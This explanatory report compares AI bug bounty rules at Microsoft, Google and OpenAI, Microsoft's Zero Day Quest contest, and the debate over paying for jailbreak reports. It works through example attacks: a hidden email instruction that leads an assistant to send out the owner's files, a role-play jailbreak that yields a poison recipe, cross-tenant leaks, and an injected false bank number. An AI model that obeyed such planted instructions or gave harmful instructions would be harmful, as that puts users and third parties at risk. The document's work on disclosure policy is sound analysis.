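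The policy also covers code that Microsoft did not write, including commercial software and open-source components, as long as the flaw affects Microsoft's service. Cloud services use a lot of this code, and a flaw exposes customers equally whoever wrote it. The Azure rules exclude "vulnerabilities in open-source components, libraries, or repositories" but include such components when they form part of the service. This probably means that a bug in an open-source library earns no bounty by itself, but may qualify if a researcher can use it to attack Azure.

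In a year, Microsoft's total bug bounty awards rose from $17 million to more than $20 million, and the number of researchers it paid rose from 344 to 562. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to the new policy.

Microsoft's "in scope by default" policy removes the need to name every product in advance, but a report must still show security impact. A critical security flaw in an obscure website can now earn an award. A biased or dangerous answer is still ineligible, even if it comes from Microsoft's best-known AI product.

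### Google's AI programme

Google used to handle AI reports under the rules for its wider bounty programmes. On October 6, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral. A missing permission check in an AI product would therefore belong in a different Google programme if the attack worked without the model.

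The reward amount depends first on the product's tier, and SecurityWeek describes three. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. The standard tier includes AI Studio, a developer tool, and Jules, a coding assistant. The third tier covers most other products with AI features.

Google's awards also depend on what the attack does. Google pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an AI system to change a victim's account or data. It pays up to $20,000 for these in flagship products and $15,000 in standard ones. For extracting sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either tier. It pays up to $5,000 for model theft or helping a phishing attack, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The smallest award is $100 for denying service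 to other users of a standard product, according to VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. Microsoft excludes denial of service for both Copilot and Azure.

Google then adjusts the award for the quality and novelty of the report, which can raise the maximum to $30,000. It uses the same multipliers as in its other programmes. In the Cloud programme, an exceptional report earns 1.5 times the normal amount, and a poor one earns half. An exceptional report must include a root cause analysis and a proposed fix. Microsoft expects an analysis of the cause, where possible, even for the standard amount. A rough but valid report therefore loses half the award at Google, compared with nine tenths at Microsoft.

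Google's maximum does not seem to have changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same $20,000 base figure in its July index. In October, Google stopped accepting some reports after a surge of automated submissions, but *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a pause in the open-source programme, not the AI one.

Google also pays for some problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Its abuse programme covers features that people can misuse on a large scale because the features lack safeguards. One example is a technique for posting enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a business's rating without being detected by Google's systems. The technique does not involve breaking into anyone's account, and the flaw may be a missing limit on how often a user can do something. Google rates such reports by probability and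 impact, and in March 2025 paid up to $13,337 for them. The AI programme combines security and abuse in one table, and the abuse categories include phishing.

Google's boundary differs from Microsoft's because Google does not always require a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, though it does want a method that works repeatedly and causes significant harm. For Maps, it would reward the technique but not a report of one business with suspicious reviews. A similar test could in principle separate a reliable universal jailbreak from a single offensive answer, but Google has not extended its abuse programme to jailbreaks. Its March 2025 rules send them to a separate channel for content issues.

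### The four reports under both sets of rules

The table shows what the four researchers could expect if the assistant from the opening section belonged to Microsoft or Google, these programmes covered it, and all four wrote good reports. The Microsoft amounts are for important and critical flaws.

| Report | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| An altered request returns another tenant's document | $10,000 or $20,000 in Copilot; $7,500 or $12,000 as information disclosure in Azure | $13,337 to $25,000 in most cloud products |
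| A hidden instruction in an email sends out the owner's files | $6,000 or $12,000 as information disclosure; $4,000 or $8,000 as inference manipulation | Up to $15,000, before any multiplier |
| A jailbreak produces instructions for a poison | $0; report as "AI derived harm" | $0; report as a content issue |
| The assistant invents a contract date | $0 | $0 |

The cross-tenant leak is the simplest to classify, because both companies offered bounties for such leaks before they sold AI assistants. In Copilot it would probably count as improper access control. At Google it would fall under the cloud rules, since the language model plays no part in the attack. If the leak were in a Workspace product, Google's main bounty programme would cover it.

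Microsoft's award for the hidden email instruction could depend on whether the victim's request for a summary of the morning's mail counts as "user interaction". If it does, the flaw is rated important and earns half as much as a critical one. Microsoft gives "one or more clicks" as an example of interaction, but the victim never clicked on the attacker's message, and the example does not settle whether an ordinary request to an assistant counts. At Google, the researcher might argue that sending files to a stranger is a rogue action, for which the maximum award is $20,000, but it is safer to assume that it counts as data exfiltration.

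Neither company would pay for a report of the poison recipe. Microsoft's staff would probably treat it as in scope for investigation if the assistant gave information that is hard to find elsewhere, but they might not if the recipe is in any library. Google's March 2025 rules likewise exclude harmful answers that are already available online. Neither company offers a reward for the specialist work of finding out how available the information already is.

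The invented contract date might not even qualify as a content issue at Microsoft. Its information integrity category covers false content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", and the assistant's mistake involves no such intent. Microsoft says its categories are not exhaustive, so a reviewer could still accept the report. Google's March 2025 rules explicitly exclude hallucinations.

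### Model theft: rewardable but hard to demonstrate

Both companies treat theft of a confidential model as a vulnerability, but Microsoft makes it difficult to prove. Google's earlier AI criteria accepted attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a proprietary model and excluded imprecise copies. Google's new programme pays up to $5,000. Microsoft's severity scale is broader and includes attackers who use only a model's answers to build a copy that works the same way. A complete report of critical model theft could earn $8,000 under Microsoft's Copilot table.

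On paper, Microsoft pays more. But its testing rules forbid researchers from accessing data without permission, including by extracting "training data, model architectures, model weights" and training code. A researcher who carried out the attack that Microsoft rates as critical could therefore break the rules and lose both the award and the safe harbour.

The two are partly compatible. Microsoft's ban applies to data that a researcher has no permission to access, so a researcher might test the method on their own model running on Microsoft's service. They might also recover a tiny part of a protected model and stop, since the rules allow an initial proof of concept, but that part may not meet the requirement for sufficient confidence or accuracy. It would be wise to ask Microsoft for permission before starting.

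Training data presents the same problem. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of confidential records as important but prohibits researchers from extracting training data. Google is less explicit, but its rules also forbid researchers to compromise data that is not their own. The companies largely agree that model theft matters but differ in how explicitly they prohibit the experiment that would prove it.

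### When a researcher disagrees

Prompt injections are hardest to classify when they harm a victim only through what the assistant says. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and Copilot gives a reader a false telephone number for their bank. A researcher could fairly argue that the injection affects someone other than the attacker, since the reader could lose money. Microsoft could reply that no data left the system and no account changed, so this is false content, which earns no bounty. Microsoft's severity scale does not resolve the argument, because it does not rate influence over the output.

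Google's rules may not help this researcher either. The phishing attacks that SecurityWeek describes insert web code into a Google-branded site, where it persists and reaches other users without a warning that it is user-generated. A false phone number that appears once in a reply is a weaker case. It would be stronger if the attacker could plant the number in many users' sessions, or if the assistant itself called the number.

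A researcher who thinks Microsoft misjudged the severity, eligibility or bounty amount has 30 days to ask for a new review. Microsoft allows one request per decision, and its second answer is final. Researchers may not press other employees to change the result, or threaten to publish unless the company pays. They may still publish under Microsoft's disclosure policy, so other people can judge whether the company was right.

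## How does Zero Day Quest work, and what has it found?

Zero Day Quest is a hacking contest that Microsoft runs for its cloud and AI products. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers could use before the vendor has a fix. During the contest, Microsoft pays extra for some of these flaws and invites the most successful researchers to its campus in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft has paid out about $3.9 million over two editions. The contest keeps the exclusions of the ordinary bounty programmes, so the extra money goes to kinds of flaw that Microsoft already pays for.

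### How researchers qualify

Each edition starts with a research challenge that anyone can enter by submitting reports through Microsoft's usual portal. Invited researchers then take part in a live hacking event. Microsoft's *Securing AI and Cloud with the Zero Day Quest* launched the first challenge on November 19, 2024, with up to $4 million in awards. That challenge ended on January 19, 2025, and the live event ran from March 3 to April 3, partly online and partly in Redmond. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest* (2025) raised the limit to $5 million for the second edition. The challenge ran from August 4 to October 4, 2025, and the live event took place in spring 2026.

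For the first live event, Microsoft offered 45 places to the researchers who had earned the most in the challenge. It also invited the top ten researchers on each of its 2024 leaderboards for Azure, Office and Dynamics, its business software. It limited the second event to 45 people in total, who could qualify through their earnings in the challenge or their record over the previous year. Qualifying by record required more than one valid report, plus an award for a critical flaw or a "high impact scenario" in cloud or AI. High-impact scenarios are attacks that a bounty programme lists as especially damaging.

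The move away from leaderboards mattered because Microsoft had ranked researchers by points, which they could earn without being paid. Humanativa, an Italian security company, published an account by a researcher who attended the first live event. In December 2023, the researcher reported flaws in Azure RTOS, an operating system for small devices. Microsoft paid nothing because the product was out of scope, but two of the flaws earned 240 points and a high place on a quarterly leaderboard. The researcher then reported more than 50 flaws in 20 Azure products, and gave up in April 2024 after disagreements with Microsoft's staff. Microsoft still invited the researcher to Redmond in early 2025.

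Under the newer rules, both routes depend on bounty awards, so a person who reports only jailbreaks cannot qualify.

Microsoft pays for the guests' flights, and in the second edition it covered up to $2,000 from abroad and $750 within North America. In Redmond, guests can work directly with Microsoft's engineers. Nearly 100 researchers also attended training during the first edition, including a course on finding flaws in AI. The Humanativa researcher enjoyed the other people and the dinners more than the hacking, because the chosen targets did not suit a specialist in reading source code.

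In April 2025, Microsoft promised to hold the contest every year. On December 5, 2026, its main bounty page still listed Zero Day Quest awards of up to $100,000 but no dates for a third edition. The first challenge opened in November and the second in August, so a third would now start later in the year than either.

### What the bonuses reward

Microsoft permanently doubled all its Copilot awards at the start of the first challenge. In its other cloud programmes, it temporarily raised awards by 50% for high-impact scenarios and for two serious types of flaw: remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on Microsoft's machines, and elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains powers that an account should not have.

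For the 2025 live event, Microsoft offered more detailed bonuses across five programmes: Copilot, Azure, Microsoft 365, Identity (its sign-in services), and Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. A flaw had to be rated important or critical to earn one.

| Where | Bonus | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | +100% | Prompt injection that steals a user's data without user interaction; code injection; leaks of sensitive data between tenants or users; tricking a server into sending requests that bypass authentication |
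| Copilot | +50% | All other qualifying flaws |
| All five programmes | +100% | Bypassing multifactor authentication |
| All five programmes | +50% | Remote code execution; other ways around authentication or authorisation; cross-tenant disclosure or elevation of privilege |
| Some programmes | +20% | Existing high-impact scenarios; some web flaws; flaws in selected preview products |

Prompt injection earned the largest bonus only if it stole data without any action by the victim. An injection that needed a click might have earned only the 50% bonus. One that merely changed Copilot's answer probably earned no bonus, since Microsoft does not rate injections that only influence the output. A researcher who already had a working injection therefore had good reason to spend the remaining days removing the need for a click and finding a way to extract data.

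In the second research challenge, Microsoft replaced most of these distinctions with a single 50% bonus. It applied to any critical flaw in the five programmes, and to high-impact scenarios in the three programmes that list them. A flaw that met both conditions received the bonus only once.

### One award, with and without the bonus

Suppose a researcher in the second challenge found a critical flaw that disclosed another Copilot user's information, and wrote a high-quality report. Microsoft would normally pay $12,000, and the bonus would add half of that, for a total of $18,000.

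If Microsoft had rated the same flaw important, the researcher would have received the usual $6,000 and no bonus. A critical rating normally doubles this award, but during the challenge it tripled it. A researcher could therefore have lost $12,000 over whether asking an assistant for a summary counts as "user interaction", which is still unresolved.

A jailbreak that affected only the person typing it would have earned no award or bonus, because the challenge's rules refer researchers to the individual programmes' out-of-scope lists, which exclude such jailbreaks.

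Report quality could matter more in a third edition than it did in the second. A poor report of the critical flaw earned $4,000 in 2025, or $6,000 with the bonus. Under the Microsoft rules in force since October 2026, an incomplete report earns $1,200. With a 50% bonus, it would earn only $1,800, while a complete report would still earn $18,000.

### A new product with the old exclusions

The 2026 live event extended Microsoft's scope in one respect, by adding its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Microsoft offered at most $8,000 for a critical information disclosure in that product, compared with $12,000 in the consumer version, and nothing for moderate flaws. The value of the data doesn't easily explain the difference, because a company's mailboxes are at least as sensitive as most people's chats.

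Microsoft also kept the main exclusions from the consumer programme and added one for insecurely designed agents that customers build themselves. A researcher who tricked a customer's agent into sending out files might therefore earn nothing if Microsoft decided that the customer had given the agent too much freedom.

The contest's training was broader than its scope. Microsoft directed participants to a session on PyRIT, its open-source tool for testing AI systems for both harmful content and security flaws.

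### Hidden flags worth up to $100,000

In March 2025, Microsoft added "flash challenges" to the live event. It set up its own accounts, hid "flags" in them and offered one award for each flag, to the first person who captured it. A flag might be the contents of a document, a phrase in an email or proof that the researcher had run a particular command. These awards replaced the usual bounty and bonus.

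The eleven flags were worth $505,000 in total. The two largest awards, $100,000 each, were for starting outside the tenant that held the flag and reading a document stored in SharePoint or an email in Exchange. A researcher who started as an ordinary user inside the tenant could earn $50,000 for reaching the same material. Microsoft excluded attacks on SharePoint and Exchange that needed action by the victim or relied on forged email.

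Microsoft offered $50,000 for the one Copilot flag, about four times what it now pays for a critical information disclosure in Copilot. Microsoft published the identifier of a Copilot user and asked researchers to access that user's conversation history from their own test accounts. The challenge ran for only nine days. A contestant could in principle have won it by exploiting an ordinary permission error, without sending the model any unusual instructions.

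The flags also gave researchers a safer way to prove a cross-tenant flaw. Researchers usually test for one between two tenants they own, which leaves doubt about whether the attack would work on a stranger's account. In the flash challenges, Microsoft owned the target and invited researchers to break in, so they could complete the attack without exposing anyone's data.

Microsoft's summary of the event mentions the challenges but not their results, so it is unclear how many flags anyone captured. The Humanativa researcher recalls a 17-year-old winning what was probably the highest payout ever at an event of this kind, but doesn't give the amount or describe the flaw.

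### What researchers found

Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) gives totals for the first edition, and *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* (Kovacs, 2026) gives totals for the second. The 2025 totals cover both the research challenge and the live event, and ITPro describes the 2026 totals as covering both too.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
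| Reports submitted | More than 600 | Nearly 700 |
| Awards paid | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Maximum available | $4 million | $5 million |
| Share of the maximum paid | 40% | 46% |
| High-impact flaws | No figure given | About 80 |

The number of reports rose by about a sixth, while the awards rose by more than two fifths. The totals alone do not show whether researchers found more serious flaws in the second edition, because Microsoft had changed the bonuses and added a product. The first edition's total may be slightly low because staff were still evaluating reports when Microsoft published it.

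About one report in nine in the second edition led to a high-impact flaw. Microsoft, as quoted by Kovacs, said these findings included exposed credentials, access between tenants, weak identity controls and chains of server-side request forgery. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a company's server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly.

Such flaws become more dangerous in combination. For example, a researcher might find that a cloud service fetches any web address a user gives it. The researcher supplies an internal address, and the server returns a credential meant for another part of the system. If that part accepts the credential without checking which customer the request concerns, an attacker could read other customers' files. Fixing any one of the three weaknesses might stop this attack, but the other two could still contribute to different attacks.

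Microsoft's wording suggests that many researchers found only part of such a chain. It said that problems found in authorised test environments could affect other tenants "if combined with execution or network-level vulnerabilities". This is consistent with the contest rules, which forbid participants from using anyone else's credentials. The 80 findings are therefore not necessarily 80 ways to get directly into a customer's account.

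### How many of the flaws involved AI?

Microsoft's figure of about 80 flaws combines cloud and AI services, and the types of flaw Microsoft names are all older than AI assistants. Some of the flaws may still have been in AI products. For example, Copilot runs on servers that an attacker might trick into sending requests, and it must keep each account's data separate.

Even a separate count for AI products would not show how many flaws involved a language model. The missing permission check that leaked a document between tenants A and B was in an AI assistant, so Microsoft could reasonably have counted it as an AI finding, although the model played no part. To judge how well Copilot resists prompt injection, outsiders would need to know how many injections succeeded, what each one achieved and roughly how much effort researchers put into finding them.

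It is just as hard to tell whether the bonuses changed what people looked for. The flaws Microsoft named in 2026 resemble those it had paid extra for a year earlier, such as cross-tenant access, but they are also among the flaws that earn the most year-round. Microsoft would have to compare reports from before, during and after the contest to separate the effect of the bonuses from researchers' usual preferences.

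### What the unspent money means

Microsoft left $2.4 million of the first maximum unspent and $2.7 million of the second. These were limits, and Microsoft did not promise to pay out the full amount. Using up $5 million would have taken 278 critical Copilot disclosures at $18,000 each, or 50 awards at $100,000, the most Microsoft pays for one flaw in the contest, according to ITPro. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) mentions a single award of $200,000 during the same year, but it probably came from another programme because it exceeds that cap.

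The gap could have several causes. Researchers may have found fewer serious flaws than the limit allowed for, or spent their time on other companies' bounties. Microsoft's staff may have rated reports lower than their finders had hoped. The company may have chosen a large figure to attract attention, without expecting to reach it. Any of these could explain the unspent money, so it is poor evidence that the products are secure.

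The totals suggest that the limit itself did not prevent Microsoft from paying for any qualifying report. The $2.7 million was not available for jailbreaks, because Microsoft offered it under rules that exclude them.

### Other live contests

Other organisers hold hacking contests with a different format. At Pwn2Own, the best known, contestants prepare an attack in advance and try to make it work against a target on site. SecurityWeek reported that hackers earned $1 million at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 for attacks on car entertainment systems and electric vehicle chargers, and $320,000 at Zeroday.Cloud for attacks on open-source software.

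Zero Day Quest paid more than either, but it ran for months and accepted hundreds of written reports, so the totals are a poor measure of which contest was harder or more useful. A more important difference is who can authorise the testing. An independent organiser can buy a car charger or install open-source software on its own machine and let people attack it. SharePoint Online and Copilot run on Microsoft's servers alongside real customers' data, and only Microsoft can permit outsiders to attack them. Microsoft therefore sets the rules and judges the results, without an independent referee.

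### Publication and the Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft presents the contest as part of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide effort to improve security. Under the initiative's three principles, products should be secure by design (engineers consider attacks while planning a product), secure by default (protections are on from the start), and secure in operation (staff keep watching for attacks and improving the defences). Microsoft says it shares what it learns from the contest across the company. In 2026 it concluded from the findings that tenants need stronger isolation from one another and that weak controls should be corrected earlier in development.

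This approach could make a report more valuable than the fix for a single flaw. If several researchers trick different servers into fetching internal addresses, Microsoft can repair each server, or it can change the shared code so that new services refuse such requests. But it has not published enough detail about the contest's findings for outsiders to check how often it changes shared code.

Microsoft encourages participants to publish their findings once it has dealt with the flaw, and offers to help through blogs, podcasts and videos. It has also promised to issue a CVE for every critical flaw, even if customers do not need to do anything. Microsoft can repair cloud services without customers noticing, but with a public entry they can at least learn that the flaw existed.

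The promise does not cover flaws rated important, such as an injection that steals files after one click. It also excludes jailbreaks reported as content issues, which have no severity rating.

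## Why do companies leave jailbreaks and harmful outputs out?

Most companies that refuse reports of jailbreaks and harmful outputs do so mainly because they think a bounty is the wrong tool, and they do not deny that the problems are real. Google, for example, accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" on its systems but pays nothing for reports of them. Several of the companies' reasons justify refusing a particular report, but none justifies refusing every jailbreak.

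Piao and colleagues counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour of the model | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "a security/usability trade-off" |
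| No possible patch | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" |

The largest group of vendors wanted evidence of more harm, and only two vendors cited the difficulty of fixing the flaw. The counts are small and cover every type of AI flaw, so some of these vendors may not have had jailbreaks in mind.

### Flaws without a direct fix

OpenAI has argued most fully that safety issues do not fit a bounty because they are hard to fix. It wrote in the rules of its original programme that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

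The reports about the assistant show the difference. An engineer can add the missing permission check between tenants A and B, then resend the altered request to confirm that it fails. No similar code change would fix the role play that produced a poison recipe. The developer can train the model to refuse that story, but a slightly different one may still work, and the model may start refusing chemistry students' questions. Even Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), who support broader reporting, note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a remedy may involve retraining a model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

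Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They add that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so he has relevant experience but also a stake in outside testing.

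The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a developer may be able to block a known jailbreak quickly without being able to fix the weakness behind it. Conventional bounties have the same problem, since fixing one database injection flaw does not stop programmers from writing another.

OpenAI has since softened its position, though it still explicitly excludes jailbreaks. Under the safety bounty it opened in March 2026, OpenAI may pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Staff can therefore consider whether a particular flaw can be fixed, instead of assuming that safety flaws can't be.

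### An unlimited supply

Google wrote in December 2024 that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, so it would need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, and it could not find a good one.

A vendor can spend its whole bounty budget on jailbreaks without lowering the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a product has fifty findable bugs and the vendor pays $5,000 for each. It spends $250,000 and fixes all fifty. Now suppose the vendor pays $1,000 for any jailbreak, a practised researcher can find one with $200 worth of work, and each fix blocks only one wording. Researchers make $800 on every report, so they keep sending them. The same $250,000 pays for 250 reports, but an attacker can still find another jailbreak with $200 worth of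 work. Cutting the reward to $250 would pay for 1,000 reports with the same result.

The example makes conventional bounties look more effective than they are, because new code brings new bugs. Microsoft's payouts have gone up, and nobody takes that as a sign that its bounties failed. A more realistic aim is to make flaws expensive to find. By that standard, paying for jailbreaks is worthwhile if the reports help the vendor raise an attacker's costs. If the 250 reports helped it build a filter that raised the cost of finding the next jailbreak from $200 to $20,000, the supply of jailbreaks would still be unlimited, but far fewer people could afford to find one.

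There is some evidence that safeguards differ in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every system it tested, but found that protection had improved and varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. That supports Google's concern about the number of jailbreaks, but it also suggests that the number depends on what the developer has built.

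A vendor can also pay for each new jailbreak method instead of each working prompt. If all 250 reports hide the forbidden request inside a piece of fiction, the vendor could pay $5,000 to the first person who documents the method and treat the others as duplicates until it has a fix. Staff could then test later reports against the fix and count any that still work as new. This would not settle every case, but it would provide a way to apply Google's "first reporter wins" rule to jailbreaks.

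Alternatively, the vendor can set a high threshold for payment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biology questions, so OpenAI knew the cost of the main prize in advance.

Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. But jailbreaks were still out of scope when it opened its separate AI programme ten months later.

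### Results that do not repeat

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same conditions. Closely related models also respond differently, and a flaw may disappear after an update and later return. Google found that even with a well-written report and a clear video, its staff sometimes could not tell whether the report was wrong, they were making a mistake, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred attempts.

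An attack that rarely works is hard to reproduce. If it works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts. If it works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent only if they work at least 50% of the time.

Requiring attacks to work reliably makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. A person seeking a poison recipe can run 300 attempts with a short script, so a jailbreak that usually fails may still work. If an attacker emailed a prompt injection that works 1% of the time to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, it would succeed about 100 times. A vendor could accept reports of less reliable attacks by asking researchers for the logs and a success rate, such as 12 out of 1,000 attempts.

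Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors test submitted examples automatically and rerun them after each update, because a flaw fixed in one version can reappear in the next. These methods set a standard of evidence and apply equally to prompt injections, which succeed just as unpredictably.

### Expected behaviour and public information

Several vendors say that harmful outputs are normal behavior for such models. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, because nobody expects their makers to prevent them from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. An assistant that writes an insulting poem on request is arguably also just doing what the user asked.

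The argument works best for hallucinations. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only require updating the training data. A report is much more useful if it describes an easy way to get messages past the filter.

A jailbreak is much closer to that second kind of report. The developer trained the assistant to refuse requests for poison recipes, so it can hardly describe the recipe as intended. The developer can still say that it expects occasional failures, but that doesn't cover a method that produces failures on demand.

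Some companies also reject reports of harmful answers if people can find the same information elsewhere. Google's 2023 rules said this, and OpenAI's safety bounty excludes information that is "easily findable via search engines". This is sensible, since an assistant adds little danger by repeating information that is already available. But the rule has to be applied to each answer separately, and it is only useful if some harmful answers contain information that people can't find elsewhere.

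Even when harmful information is already public, an AI assistant may make it easier to use by collecting scattered facts, correcting a beginner's mistakes and answering follow-up questions. Anthropic accounts for this in a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it treats a technique as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

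Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that identified the flaw before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but identifying it now gives them none because ordinary scanners can do the same. Staff therefore have to judge a model's answer against what was available at the time.

### Single reports and trends

When Google opened its AI programme in October 2025, it said that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It asked people to report these issues from inside the product, with details of the model and the context. Google also said that fixing such issues requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", an explanation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and dispute.

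Google's position is strongest on bias. Suppose an assistant suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same qualifications. One pair of answers may differ by chance, but a consistent gap across 1,000 pairs would be worth investigating. A company that paid for each bad answer would reward people for reporting only the worst examples. Cattell and colleagues share this concern, but they also warn that a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

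However, a researcher can collect the 1,000 pairs and submit them together, and a vendor could pay for that study. A universal jailbreak requires less collecting because it already works on a whole set of questions. Google's argument is therefore a better reason to reject reports of isolated biased or false answers than to reject reports of universal jailbreaks.

### Why prompt injection is different

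Prompt injection shares most of the features that supposedly justify excluding jailbreaks. No simple patch removes it, attackers can reword it endlessly, and it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage from Britain's NCSC that lists both jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection among the ways of bypassing safeguards.

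Most bug bounty policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, but most that mention jailbreaks exclude them. If companies decided mainly by how hard a problem is to fix, they would treat the two alike.

Vendors could answer that they can at least block the effects of an injection. The company in the white-text email example can stop its assistant from sending files to unknown addresses, whatever the model has read. This is an advantage, but developers can also put a filter between the model and the user to catch poison recipes, and both defences are imperfect.

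A clearer difference is that a prompt injection has a victim other than the attacker. Google's 2023 rules accepted injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts, but excluded harmful content that users generated in their own sessions. SecurityWeek reports that Google's 2025 programme excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks but pays for attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive data. An injection can evidently still earn a reward for its effect on someone else. The victim may also be the company itself, as when an attacker steals a model.

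This test is practical because a security team can see that a file has left an account and knows whose file it was. But Google says a jailbreak's impact is "hard to assess" because the effect is on the user's own session.

### Harm outside the conversation

The own-session argument is based only on damage inside the conversation. This is reasonable for a rude poem, because the only person who reads it asked for it. It works poorly for weapons, because somebody who persuades an assistant to explain how to make a poison is the attacker, and the people at risk are outside the conversation and may never have used the product.

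Google already counts harm to third parties in other programmes. It pays for reports of a repeatable way to post fake reviews on Maps, although the people harmed are strangers misled into choosing a bad restaurant. OpenAI's safety bounty likewise pays for reports of ways around its controls on automated accounts, without requiring the researcher to name a victim.

A jailbreak in June 2026 affected people outside the sessions in which it happened. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, apparently to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

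The government later lifted the controls. The jailbreak's severity remained in dispute, and Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The episode is evidence that a government considered the output dangerous to others and that a company can temporarily lose its product because of a jailbreak, but not that anybody used the jailbreak to do harm.

Bounties routinely pay for reports of flaws that have not yet caused harm, so a vendor could not consistently reject the recipe just because it does harm only if it works and somebody uses it. The researcher who found the leak between tenants A and B would earn a reward even if no criminal had noticed it. Security teams can pay that reward with some confidence because they have an established way to estimate how bad the leak could have been.

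### Why the usual severity score does not work

That method is often the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability out of 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Raters mark each effect as none, low or high. Many bounty programmes tie their rewards to this score.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) can score the hidden instruction in the white-text email. Counting only the loss of confidential files, the attack scores 7.5 under version 3.1, or 6.5 if the victim's request for a summary counts as user interaction. The poison recipe is rated "none" for its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it scores zero regardless of how many people the poison could kill.

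A rater could get a higher score by treating the jailbreak as a loss of integrity, since the attacker has changed how the system behaves. But this does little to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rated different forms of jailbreak under CVSS and under a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Most had the same impact and ease of attack, and so the same severity. The two methods also disagreed, with six of the threats in the review rated critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

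Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar lack of variation in scores across 56 attacks on language models. Three AI models scored eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model extraction, using CVSS and three other systems. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning, then averaged and rounded the three scores for each factor. This may have removed some real differences, so the scoring systems are probably not the only reason the scores varied so little. Systems with more general factors distinguished the attacks better.

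### Other ways to rate harm

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) recommends keeping CVSS scores for security flaws and creating a separate table for safety issues. CVSS works when an injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order. But the severity of hateful language depends on where it appears, and the same words do more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Each company would therefore define its own worst outcomes and pay according to how severe, repeatable and exposed a result is, regardless of how clever the jailbreak was.

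Barlow writes for Intigriti, a bounty platform that designs such tables for its customers. The approach works well for brand damage or regulatory breaches, but less well for weapons, because a company's own losses may not reflect the danger to everyone else.

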